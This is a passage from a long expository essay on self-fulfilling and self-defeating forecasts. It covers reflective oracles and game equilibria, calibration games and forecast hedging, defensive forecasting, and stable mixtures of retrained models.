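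In this simple world the agent could have compared the amounts directly, but the call becomes useful when the world contains other agents of the same kind. The agent submits E's code to the oracle without running it, so it always stops after one call and can't start an infinite regress. The call also deals with ties. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an agent could use the oracle to estimate both utilities very precisely and still not know whether they were exactly equal.

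### From agents to equilibria and back

Suppose two of these agents play Matching Pennies, where action 1 is heads and winning has a utility of 1. The first agent plays heads with probability r and the second with probability q. The first agent's expected utility is q for heads and 1 − q for tails, so its program E outputs 1 with probability (1 + q − (1 − q))/2 = q. The same calculation gives 1 − r for the second agent.

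If either q or r differs from 0.5, the oracle gives a definite answer, which leads to the same contradiction as in the ordinary game. Only q = r = 0.5 is consistent, so the two agents together form a two-part liar program.

This works for any number of agents. In a Nash equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best against the other players' probabilities. If one of two actions is better, the player must choose it, but if they are equally good, the player may choose between them with any probabilities. A reflective oracle's answers to the agents' queries meet the same conditions, so the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all of those queries. All the randomness in the agents' choices comes from the oracle's answers, and the theory treats opponents as ordinary parts of each agent's environment.

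The converse is also true. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each can keep left or right. The game has three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a fair coin. If the oracle answers the two drivers' queries with the odds corresponding to any one of these equilibria, it is reflective on those queries, and the stronger existence result guarantees that suitable answers exist for all other queries. Each equilibrium therefore corresponds to at least one reflective oracle, and the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium the drivers play.

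The definition doesn't favor an oracle with which the drivers pass safely. With the coin-tossing oracle, they collide half the time because each driver's call to the oracle is independent of the other's. Requiring only that the oracle be reflective doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs, just as requiring only accuracy didn't determine which of three possible forecasts of a bank run the newspaper would print.

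### The grain of truth

These agents know exactly what they are facing, whereas real players usually have to learn how their opponents behave. Bayesian players start with probabilities for their opponents' possible strategies and update them as they play. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game if each initially gave positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

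This is hard to guarantee. Suppose each player considers a certain list of strategies. The best strategy given those beliefs may not be on the list. Adding it changes the opponent's beliefs, so the opponent's best strategy may now be another one that isn't on the list, and so on.

A few small lists do work. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players repeat this game and consider only strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, one of them is a best strategy for the player. But the list no longer works if it also includes "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move.

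*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses reflective oracles to construct a very large set of strategies that does work. It contains every strategy that a program can compute with access to a given reflective oracle, including all ordinary computable strategies. A Bayesian player with beliefs about this set can also compute a best strategy using the oracle, so that strategy is already in the set. Some programs never stop, and then the probabilities of their possible outputs add up to less than 1. The oracle's answers divide the missing probability between the outputs in the same way for every program that queries it. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three original authors, later wrote that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and supplied a complete proof.

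Earlier impossibility results had suggested that no large set could work. John Nachbar's results, published in 1997 and 2005, assume among other things that for every random strategy in the set there is a definite one that only makes moves the random one plays with at least some minimum probability. The new set doesn't satisfy this assumption, because it contains a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle what program number t on a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite. Every definite strategy is on that list, so each eventually makes a move that this strategy would never make.

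In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another difficulty. Rational players of Matching Pennies randomize only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them, and a tiny random change in the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set excludes such arbitrary changes. They add that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the two actions are worth exactly the same, by dividing up the missing probability of programs that never stop. This answers the formal objection, but it relies heavily on the oracle, which has to fine-tune everyone's beliefs to keep the players indifferent.

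A grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know what game they are in. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian players repeat Matching Pennies without knowing the rules. One repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and could win all of them by always playing heads. Neither player experiments, because each started out almost sure that any departure from the routine would mean no reward ever again. Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while, then picks again. The random picks make the players explore, and the probability that each is playing almost as well as possible against the others approaches 1.

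### How far one can compute the oracle

The proof from Kakutani's theorem doesn't show how to construct an oracle, but Leike and colleagues found a program that approximates one. At stage k, it considers the first k queries on a list, rounds the odds to multiples of 1/2ᵏ and runs the programs involved for k steps. It keeps odds that break neither condition as far as those runs show, and revises earlier choices when it reaches a dead end. It revises each choice only finitely often, so its odds converge to those of a reflective oracle, but in general no one watching the program can tell when that has happened. Functions that a program can approximate in this way, without any known limit on the error at a given time, are called "limit-computable".

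A reflective oracle therefore can't, in general, decide whether programs halt, as a halting oracle does. If every reflective oracle could, a program could use this ability to compute the limit-computable oracle's odds for a query about the program itself. The program could then do the opposite with certainty, which is impossible. According to Leike and colleagues, the random answers remove just enough information to prevent this.

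Limit-computability makes the construction more realistic, but it does not explain why separate agents would all have the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for an agent predicting its own behavior. The problem is serious for opponents with nothing in common. If one driver's oracle favors left and the other's favors right, the drivers crash even though each oracle is reflective.

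Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, object that a reflective oracle arbitrarily divides up the missing probability of programs that never stop. They propose an oracle that answers questions about one predictor, a weighted average of all programs that can consult the oracle under certain limits. It too can answer at random when the probability is exactly p, but it leaves the missing probability out. But all agents have to share the same prior beliefs and can consult the oracle only a limited number of times for each action, which limits how many steps ahead they can plan.

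The same work shows that the link to Nash equilibrium depends on causal decision theory as well as on the oracle. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues predict their own actions along with everything else, and treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical copies playing the prisoner's dilemma can then both cooperate, which is not a Nash equilibrium. Either type of oracle can support such agents, because random answers make mutual prediction consistent without determining how an agent should use the predictions.

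### Predictors that settle on the threshold

A logical inductor handles self-reference without an oracle. It is a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. *Logical Induction* (2016) treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. No trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss.

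Suppose each day has its own statement, which is true exactly if its price that day is below 50 cents. If the prices stayed around 40 cents, every statement would be true, and a trader could keep buying shares for 40 cents and collecting $1. If they stayed around 60 cents, a trader could profit by selling. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes how the prices converge to 50 cents, or to whatever other threshold the statements use.

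On any given day, the statement is still either true, because the price is below 50 cents, or false, because it isn't. A trader who could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would profit every time. *Logical Induction* excludes such traders by requiring orders to change continuously with the price. The procedure doesn't need to randomize. The defenders of definite forecasts assumed that people respond continuously, whereas here only the traders, who test the forecasts, have to.

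Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves a related result for a predictor of sequences of zeros and ones. Solomonoff induction averages the predictions of all programs, giving simpler programs more weight. Ideally the predictor would be one of the hypotheses it averages over, but no program can compute the standard version. If the programs can use an oracle with definite answers, computing the best predictor for them takes a stronger oracle, and programs that use the stronger oracle need a better predictor still. A reflective oracle ends this regress, because the predictor is then one of the programs that use the oracle.

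Kusum shows that this predictor is calibrated on every sequence, including one designed to defeat it. Calibration is measured by a weighted average of the forecast errors, where each forecast's weight is a computable, and therefore continuous, function of the forecast. If the total weight grows without limit, the average error goes to zero. The proof compares the predictor with a copy whose probabilities are shifted slightly to correct a suspected bias. If the bias persisted, the copy's advantage would grow without limit, but any copy that a program can compute from the predictor can gain only a limited advantage over it.

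For the town by the river, the theorem implies that the forecasts must approach 50%. If infinitely many were below 48%, one could give weight only to forecasts below 49%. The river would flood every time, so the average error would stay above 50 percentage points, which contradicts the theorem. The same reasoning rules out infinitely many forecasts above 52%. With equal weights, the theorem then implies that the river floods in about half of all years. Yet each forecast is off by about 50 points, because the flood is either certain or impossible once the town hears the forecast.

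### Caie's proposition

In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie raised a similar problem for a person's beliefs. Let C be a proposition that is true exactly when your credence, or degree of belief, in C is below one half. If your credence is 0.4, C is true, and if it is 0.6, C is false. If you know your credence, you can therefore always work out that it is wrong.

Caie used the case to argue that accuracy can require credences that break the laws of probability. Suppose you have credence x in C and y in its negation, and you want the smallest total squared error. The laws of probability require x + y = 1. The best you can do under that rule is x = y = 0.5, which makes C false and gives an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If you keep x at 0.5 but raise y to 1, C is still false, the error in y falls to zero, and the total error is 0.25. No other pair does better, but these credences add up to 1.5.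 The argument assumes that a rational person should choose credences for the accuracy they bring about, and Hilary Greaves's cases cast doubt on that assumption.

One reply is to allow mixed credences. You might have a credence of 0.5 or 0.49 with equal probability, so that C is true half the time and your odds are consistent, like the oracle's for the liar program. This does little for someone who can tell which credence they ended up with, because they then know whether C is true. It doesn't improve accuracy either, since the expected error of a mixture is the average of the errors of its parts. If C instead refers to your average credence, randomizing no longer helps, because the average is a single number on one side of the threshold.

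Another reply uses imprecise credences, which represent a person's opinion by a set of numbers instead of one. Take the set containing only 0 and 1. A credence of 0 would make C true, so the right response to it is 1, and a credence of 1 would make C false, so the right response to it is 0. Replacing each number with the right response to it therefore gives the same set, even though both numbers change. This avoids both randomness and a definite wrong credence, but only if it is indeterminate whether someone with such a set has a credence below one half. If C were "you do not have a definite credence of one half or more", anyone with an imprecise credence would make it plainly true, and could know that it was.

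## The view that random forecasts can always be calibrated

A reflective oracle has to be right about every program. A weather forecaster who only wants to be calibrated has an easier task, which requires very little randomness and no oracle or knowledge of the weather.

The problem came from Bayesian statistics. In 1982 Philip Dawid showed in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that forecasters who obey the laws of probability and update on the evidence must be certain that they will be calibrated, but they can be wrong. If it has rained on half of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, they can't shift their next forecasts just to make up for it, because that would break the rules by which they update. Dawid doubted that any set of initial beliefs could guarantee calibration whatever the weather.

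### A game against the weather

Suppose an adversary chooses the weather and wants to make the forecaster look bad. If the forecaster follows a deterministic rule, the adversary can work out each day's forecast in advance from the record so far. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, used this to settle Dawid's question in a single page. When the forecast is x, let the adversary make it rain with probability

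f(x) = x + ½ if x ≤ ½, and f(x) = 1 − x if x > ½.

The chance of rain after a forecast of a is f(a), which is 80% when the forecast is 30%, and 30% when the forecast is 70%. This function has no fixed point. On the days with a given forecast a, rain occurs independently with probability f(a), so the frequency of rain on those days approaches f(a), which never equals a.

In a comment on the paper, Dawid gave a different proof, in which it rains if and only if the forecast is below 50%. This is the same as the threshold event except when the forecast is exactly 50%. The forecasts fail even a very coarse test that only separates the days with a forecast below 50% from the rest.

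Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who can randomize wins this game, bringing the frequencies as close to the forecasts as desired whatever the adversary does. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far, but has to choose today's weather without seeing today's draw. An adversary who sees the draw, as the town by the river does, can still win.

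The shortest proof reverses the order of play. Suppose the adversary had to announce a plan for the weather first, possibly a random one. Each day the forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain, given the weather so far, and announce it rounded to, say, the nearest 10%. In the long run these forecasts would be calibrated, up to rounding error. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. It implies that if the forecaster can do this well against any plan announced in advance, then some random strategy does equally well against every plan without knowing it.

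Hart (2022), who wrote up this proof in full, showed that N³ days are enough for a calibration error of at most 1/N. The calibration error is the average distance between forecast and frequency, with each forecast weighted by how often the forecaster used it. This result guarantees an error of at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days, and at most one percentage point after a million days, or more than 2,700 years of daily forecasts.

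The proof also gives no practical method. It treats the whole series of days as one game, in which a strategy specifies a forecast for every possible history. With eleven possible forecasts and only ten days, there are 11¹⁰²³ deterministic strategies, a number with more than a thousand digits.

### Hedging against past errors

In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) found a method simple enough to carry out by hand. For each forecast on the grid, the forecaster keeps a running gap, the number of rainy days with that forecast minus the number there should have been. Suppose the forecaster has announced 40% on 20 days, and it rained on 10 of them. There should have been 8 rainy days, so the gap is +2. Suppose the forecaster has also announced 50% on 10 days, and it rained on 2 of them. There should have been 5, so the gap is −3.

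If some forecast has a gap of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, the forecaster finds two neighboring forecasts where the lower one has a positive gap and the higher one a negative gap. Such a pair always exists, because the sign of the gap must change from positive to negative somewhere between 0% and 100%. It can't rain on less than 0% of days or more than 100%, so the gap can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%.

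The forecaster then picks one of the two at random, with probabilities that make the expected gap zero. Here the probabilities are 3/5 for 40% and 2/5 for 50%, since 3/5 × 2 − 2/5 × 3 = 0. The forecast with the smaller gap gets the higher probability.

To see what this achieves, take the sum of the squared gaps as a score for the whole record, with lower being better. These two gaps contribute 4 + 9 = 13. If the forecaster announces 40% and it rains, the gap at 40% grows from 2 to 2.6 and its square from 4 to 6.76. The other cases work the same way:

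| Forecast | Change in the score if it rains | Change if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +2.76 | −1.44 |
| 50% | −2.75 | +3.25 |
| 40% with probability 3/5, 50% with probability 2/5 | +0.56 on average | +0.44 on average |

An adversary who could predict the forecast would choose rain after 40% and dry weather after 50%, and the forecaster's record would get steadily worse. If the forecaster chooses between 40% and 50% at random, neither rain nor dry weather makes the record much worse.

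The reason becomes clear if one splits the change into two parts. Write G for the gap of the chosen forecast c, and let a be 1 for rain and 0 for dry weather. The score then changes by

(G + a − c)² − G² = 2G(a − c) + (a − c)².

The last part is never more than 1 on any day, but G(a − c) can be large because gaps can become large. The odds make the average of G zero, so the term containing a cancels. This leaves the probability of the lower forecast, times its gap, times the distance between the two forecasts, which doesn't depend on the weather. In the example, this is 3/5 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.12.

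If the gaps were a hundred times larger, +200 and −300, announcing 40% for certain could add 240 to the score in one day, and announcing 50% could add 300. The random choice would add only about 24 on average. If the two forecasts were 40% and 41%, it would add less than 3. For comparison, someone who announces 50% every day while it rains every day has a gap of 500 after 1,000 days and a score of 250,000.

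Foster and Hart get the best guarantee from a small variation, in which the forecaster divides each gap by the number of days with that forecast. The average errors in the example are then +10 and −30 percentage points, and the probabilities become 3/4 and 1/4. If forecasts are spaced 1/N apart, the long-run calibration error is at most 1/(2N), or half a percentage point for whole-percentage forecasts. No method can guarantee a smaller error with the same spacing, because the true chance of rain might always be halfway between two allowed forecasts.

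Foster and Hart call this procedure "backcasting" because the forecaster only arranges for today's error to offset earlier ones, without looking ahead. Dawid's Bayesian forecaster was not allowed to make this kind of correction.

### How little randomness this takes

The two forecasts are always adjacent, so the public would hardly notice the randomization. The same is true of an earlier method that Foster published in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999), where he remarks that the randomization "only hides the last digit of the forecast". *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes a later method by Sham Kakade and Foster, which first calculates a definite number and then rounds it at random. For example, if forecasts must be multiples of five percentage points, 89% would be rounded to 90% with probability 0.8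 and to 85% with probability 0.2, which averages 89%.

Hiding one digit changes the result of the game partly because the usual definition of calibration treats 69.9% and 70% as separate forecasts, each with its own record. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) examines the impossibility proof closely and concludes that calibration is unstable under small changes in its definition.

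Foster and Hart therefore propose continuous calibration, which pools nearby forecasts. A forecast of 44% counts partly towards the record for 40% and partly towards the record for 50%, and the shares change gradually as the forecast changes. A natural choice is 3/5 to 40% and 2/5 to 50%. If the pooled gaps are again +2 and −3, the weighted gap at 44% is zero, so the forecaster can announce 44%. The shares equal the probabilities in the random method, but the forecaster now divides each error between the two records instead of tossing a coin to choose one.

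This makes the guarantee stronger in one respect, because definite forecasts can achieve continuous calibration even if everyone hears them before the event. With a forecast of 44%, the sum of the squared gaps rises by 0.16 if it rains and 0.10 if it doesn't. These amounts are certain instead of averages, so the adversary gains nothing by knowing the forecast.

But it is a weaker achievement, because the pooled record can look excellent while the town by the river hears a forecast that is wrong by about 50 points every year. The same is true of the reflective-oracle predictor that Kusum studied.

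Foster and Hart reply that sharp cutoffs seldom bring much benefit. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 70% is almost indifferent at 69% or 71%, so choosing at random near the cutoff does little harm and can even help in learning the value of each action. If the town followed this advice, and put up sandbags with a probability that rose gradually from 0 at a forecast of 45% to 1 at a forecast of 55%, then a forecast of 50% would be exactly right. This smooths the response by moving the randomness from the forecaster to the audience. It works only if the audience cooperates, and a school district or a hospital may have good reasons to treat everyone on the same side of a cutoff alike.

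A forecaster can also avoid randomness by being slightly vague. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, let the forecaster announce a narrow interval, which they judge by whichever end turns out closer to the outcome. Given the earlier gaps, the forecaster says "40% to 50%". If it rains, the upper end counts, and the gap of −3 shrinks to −2.5. If it stays dry, the lower end counts, and the gap of +2 shrinks to 1.6. The calibration error falls in proportion to 1/T over T days, whereas randomized point forecasts can guarantee only 1/√T in their setting. The gain comes from a more lenient test, though, because the forecaster doesn't have to say in advance which end to judge.

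### Minimax and fixed points

The method for making random forecasts that pass the usual test relies on the minimax theorem, while the method for making definite forecasts that pass the continuous test relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The difference hardly matters when the only outcomes are rain and no rain, because with either method the forecaster only has to find where a row of numbers changes sign.

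With many possible outcomes, minimax problems are much easier to solve than fixed-point problems. Linear programming, a standard technique, solves minimax problems quickly, but finding fixed points leads back to the class PPAD, for which nobody knows a fast method. Foster and Hart's general construction also requires a fixed point to randomize only between nearby forecasts. A forecaster willing to randomize between widely separated forecasts can therefore avoid a hard computation that one who randomizes only between nearby forecasts apparently cannot.

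The two kinds of forecast also have different effects in games. Suppose players repeat a game and each always chooses a best response to a forecast of what the others will do. If each player uses random calibrated forecasts, their average behavior over time approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices depend on each other, as drivers' choices do at a traffic light, and nobody gains by deviating. If they all share a definite, continuously calibrated forecast, and their responses are almost optimal and vary continuously with the forecast, they play close to a Nash equilibrium in nearly every round. The second result depends on the forecast being public and remaining correct when players respond to it.

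### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive forecasting*, used a different method, betting, to reach definite forecasts. Each day a skeptic names a stake s(p) for every forecast p the forecaster might announce. A positive stake is a bet on rain and a negative one is a bet against it. If the forecaster announces p, the skeptic wins s(p)(1 − p) if it rains and loses s(p)p if it doesn't. Some betting strategies test for calibration. For example, a skeptic who notices that it rains on more than 40% of the days with a forecast near 40% will bet on rain the next time such a forecast comes up. Forecasts pass the test if the skeptic doesn't get rich.

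The forecaster knows the stakes before choosing p. If s(p) is zero for some p, announcing that p means the skeptic neither wins nor loses. If s(p) is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 100%, so the skeptic wins nothing if it rains and loses money if it doesn't. If s(p) is negative everywhere, announcing 0% works in the same way. When the stake changes continuously with p, these are the only possibilities, so the skeptic never makes money. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits this result to Akimichi Takemura in 2004. Like logical induction, the result requires continuity, because a skeptic whose stakes jump can beat any definite forecast on the threshold event.

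In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), the forecaster deals with such skeptics by making a small random change to the forecast. This smooths the skeptics' stakes, and the forecaster can then hedge against the smoothed stakes as in the continuous case.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), a tutorial, reduces the method to tracking past errors. To test a possible forecast p, the forecaster adds up all past errors, giving more weight to those from days when the forecast was close to p. The forecaster then announces a p for which this sum is zero, found by repeatedly halving the range. If there is no such p, one of 0% or 100% works. The guarantees hold even if someone chooses the outcomes with full knowledge of the forecasts. Perdomo's result on forecasts that shape events builds on algorithms of this kind.

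The simplest case in the tutorial shows how weak a test can be. If the only requirement is that the average forecast match the average outcome, the forecaster can pass by repeating the previous day's result, 0 or 1, every day. After T days, the two averages differ by at most 1/T. On the threshold event, this forecaster alternates between 0 and 1 forever and passes the test even though every forecast is wrong.

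More demanding tests give better forecasts, and one method can satisfy several at once. Suppose the forecaster hears the predictions of 100 experts every day. Perdomo and Recht give a procedure whose total squared error is never more than about 2.3 above the best expert's, however many days pass, so it does well if at least one expert does. This comparison scores the expert on the outcomes that actually occurred, which might have been different if the forecaster had published the expert's predictions instead.

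### What a calibrated forecaster knows

If an ignorant forecaster can always be calibrated, calibration is poor evidence of knowledge. Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011), a review of the work that followed their theorem, makes this point with a city where dry and rainy days alternate. Three forecasters work there:

| Forecasts on dry and rainy days | Calibrated? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
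| 50% and 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0% and 100% | Yes | 0 |
| 10% and 90% | No | 0.01 |

The third forecaster is far more useful than the first but fails the test that the first one passes.

A stricter test checks the forecasts separately on odd and even days. This exposes the first forecaster, but the same forecasts would pass in a city where two dry days are always followed by two rainy ones, because half of the odd days and half of the even days are rainy. Exposing the forecaster there would require checking the days that follow two dry days. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that adding such checks cannot solve the problem, because a forecaster can pass every check that a computer program could carry out, on every possible sequence of weather.

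Sandroni extended the result to any test that ends after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes the test with a chance of at least 95%, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can do the same, whatever happens, by randomizing suitably. The proof again reverses the order of play. If nature announced its probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and pass, so by the minimax theorem there is a random strategy that passes without the announcement. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a random choice among good tests is itself a good test that the forecaster can prepare for.

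Perdomo and Recht describe an even more blatant case. Suppose a forecaster must name a river level each day, and the river should stay below the named level on 90% of days. The forecaster can achieve a perfect record without ever looking at the river by naming an impossibly high level on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth.

These results make a good calibration record less impressive than it seems. By June 2019 the website FiveThirtyEight had given a 10% chance to 107,962 events, of which 9% happened. Foster and Hart argue that calibration is so easy to achieve that it shouldn't surprise anyone, though they don't suggest that the website's staff were consciously hedging. Accuracy scores such as the squared error reflect knowledge because they reward forecasters for telling rainy days from dry ones as well as for calibration.

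They defend calibration on the grounds that it lets people use forecasts without knowing anything about the forecaster. A traveler in a strange city who hears that the chance of rain is 70% can decide whether to carry an umbrella by the same rule as at home. Without calibration, the traveler would first have to learn how often it rains there after a 70% forecast. Businesses have the same problem when one team makes forecasts and another acts on them. At a large online retailer, the purchasing team had learned to buy more than an old, uncalibrated model suggested. When the company switched to a calibrated and much more accurate model, it lost money until the team stopped adding to the forecasts.

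The argument also holds when the forecaster is ignorant. It rained on about 70% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster announced 70%, so whatever is best to do at a 70% chance of rain was also the best single choice for those days as a group. The same is true of every other forecast. So over the whole period, a traveler who trusts the forecasts does at least about as well as one who always or never carries an umbrella.

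This guarantee requires no assumption about the weather, but calibration is a low standard. Even the forecaster who says 50% every day meets it in the city where dry and rainy days alternate.

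## The view that mixing models stabilizes retraining

A company that retrains its predictive model keeps correcting past errors, as a calibrated forecaster does. But people react to each new model, so the corrections may never end, as with the threshold event. Farina and Perdomo suggest keeping the old models and choosing among them at random. They prove that if the models come from a suitable learning algorithm, the mixture is almost stable no matter how people respond.

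### Stable mixtures

Let L(θ, θ′) be the average loss of model θ′ on the data that people produce when the company deploys model θ. A single model θ is stable to within a tolerance τ if

L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ, θ′) + τ for every alternative θ′.

With a mixture, the company draws θ with set odds and deploys it, and people react to the model drawn. The mixture is stable to within τ if

average of L(θ, θ) ≤ average of L(θ, θ′) + τ for every alternative θ′,

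where both averages are over the draw. The smallest τ that works is the mixture's gap. A single stable model is the special case in which one model has a probability of 1.

For the threshold event with squared loss, suppose the forecaster announces 0.50 or 0.51 with equal probability. After 0.50 the river floods, and the loss is (1 − 0.50)² = 0.25. After 0.51 there is no flood, and the loss is 0.51² = 0.2601. The average loss is about 0.255. The river floods half the time, so the best constant forecast for these data is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, which is only about 0.005 lower.

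| Forecasts | Average loss | Loss of the best constant on the same data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 always | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 or 0.60, equally likely | 0.305 | 0.25 | 0.055 |
| 0.50 (70%) or 0.51 (30%) | 0.253 | 0.21 | 0.043 |
| 0.50 or 0.51, equally likely | 0.255 | 0.25 | 0.005 |

Mixing alone therefore does not guarantee stability. An equal mix of 0 and 1 is further from stable than always announcing 0.50, and even a mix of 0.50 and 0.51 needs the right probabilities.

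The definition is lenient in that the alternative must be one fixed model evaluated on the data from all the draws. A critic who could replace each forecast separately would change 0.50 to 1 and 0.51 to 0, and always be right.

No mixture for the threshold event has a gap of exactly zero. Every forecast is off by at least one half, so the average loss is at least 0.25, while the best constant forecast has a loss of at most 0.25. A zero gap would therefore require every forecast to be exactly 0.50, but then the river would always flood and a constant forecast of 1 would be perfect. The gap can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a second forecast close enough to 0.50.

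### From no regret to stability

A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than T, even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. These algorithms were designed for hostile opponents, but they also work when the data come from a population reacting to the model.

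Suppose a company runs a deterministic no-regret algorithm for T rounds. In round t it deploys θₜ and observes a data point zₜ from the resulting population. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the loss is bounded, the mixture that gives each of the T models a probability of 1/T is stable to within Regret(T)/T, on average over the data the company might have observed.

To prove it, fix any alternative θ*. Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of model θ on a single data point z, and let

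- gₜ = L(θₜ, θₜ) − L(θₜ, θ*), the true average advantage of θ* over θₜ on the data that θₜ brings about;
- hₜ = ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ*), the advantage on the one data point the company saw.

The advantage of θ* over the mixture is the average of the gₜ, which one can split into two parts:

(1/T) Σ gₜ = (1/T) Σ (gₜ − hₜ) + (1/T) Σ hₜ.

The last part is at most Regret(T)/T, because no fixed alternative's total loss is lower than the algorithm's by more than Regret(T). In the other part, each difference gₜ − hₜ averages zero given everything that happened before zₜ was drawn, because the company had already chosen θₜ. The running total of these differences is a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who makes only fair bets but can choose each stake based on earlier results. Its expected value is therefore zero, so only the bound Regret(T)/T remains.

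The argument involves no comparison between the data from one model and the data from another. The conditions on retraining in earlier work all limited how much the data could differ between models, whereas here a tiny change in the model may change everyone's behavior.

### Retraining on all the data

The simplest suitable algorithm fits each new model to all past data instead of only the latest. For the threshold event with squared loss, each new forecast is the average of all past outcomes. If the first forecast is 0, the flood comes, so the second forecast is 1. No flood follows, so the third is 1/2. The later forecasts are 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. Every second forecast is 1/2, and the others approach 1/2 from above, so the mixture comes to resemble the equal mix of 0.50 and 0.51.

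For losses with strong convexity γ and slopes no steeper than G, the regret of this method is at most (G²/2γ)(ln T + 1). Here G and γ are both 2, which makes the guaranteed gap (ln T + 1)/T:

| Rounds | Actual gap of the mixture | Guaranteed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.194 | 0.330 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

A forecaster who retrains only on the latest outcome still has a gap of 0.75 after 1,000 rounds.

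The algorithm uses no randomness while it runs, and the town can hear every forecast in advance. By the end, no fixed forecast would have done much better on the outcomes that occurred. The forecaster needs the random draw only to keep this property after it stops learning. Farina and Perdomo see this as a reason ordinary training methods don't produce runaway feedback in practice. Their explanation is a better fit for companies that keep their old data than for those that discard it.

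If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the company can use gradient descent, which moves the parameters a small step after each observation in the direction that lowers the loss. The gap is then at most 1.5GD/√T, where D is the largest distance between two permitted models. Squared and logarithmic losses for models with several parameters generally lack strong convexity unless the company adds a penalty. For these, online Newton step gives a gap proportional to d ln T/T, where d is the number of parameters. When people react weakly enough for a single stable model to be easy to find, gradient descent approaches it at a rate of 1/T. Allowing arbitrary reactions therefore worsens the rate by at most a logarithmic factor if the loss is strongly convex.

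These rates hold on average over many possible runs. The guarantee for a particular run includes an extra term that shrinks only as 1/√T, and Farina and Perdomo leave open whether a better guarantee is possible.

### Why a stable mixture exists

In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo gave a second proof that involves no learning. It uses a game in which the company chooses a mixture of models and a critic chooses an alternative θ′. The critic's score is the average of L(θ, θ) − L(θ, θ′) over the mixture. If the critic had to choose first, the company could deploy θ′ itself, and the score would be zero. Maurice Sion's version of the minimax theorem implies that, for any positive tolerance, the company can choose first and still find a mixture that keeps the score within that tolerance, whatever θ′ the critic then picks.

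The theorem applies because the score is linear in the odds and, when the loss is convex, concave in θ′. People's reactions determine the numbers that the odds multiply, so the theorem applies even if those numbers jump from one model to the next. Randomization plays the same role here as it did for the threshold event, where it filled the gap in the graph with a vertical line.

The loss has to be convex. In a counterexample by Farina and Perdomo, the outcome z always equals the forecast, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², so a forecast scores better the further it is from the outcome. Every deployed forecast therefore has the worst possible loss, 1. For any mixture of forecasts, a constant forecast of either 0 or 1 would have an average loss at least 0.25 lower on the outcomes that the mixture produces. The example is artificial, but the limitation matters because a neural network's loss is generally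 not convex in its parameters.

### Several companies, and people who remember

When several companies' navigation apps direct drivers through the same city, each company's data depend on the others' models. If every company runs a no-regret algorithm, almost the same proof shows that their joint history is a stable mixture. This means that if one past round is drawn at random and every company deploys its model from that round, no company can gain much by switching to another fixed model.

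The theorem requires the companies to draw the same round. Suppose that, while learning, two apps each recommended the left road half the time and the right road half the time, but never the same road in the same round. If they then drew rounds separately, they would send all their users to the same road half the time, which never happened during learning. Competing companies may find it difficult to coordinate their draws, or may not want to.

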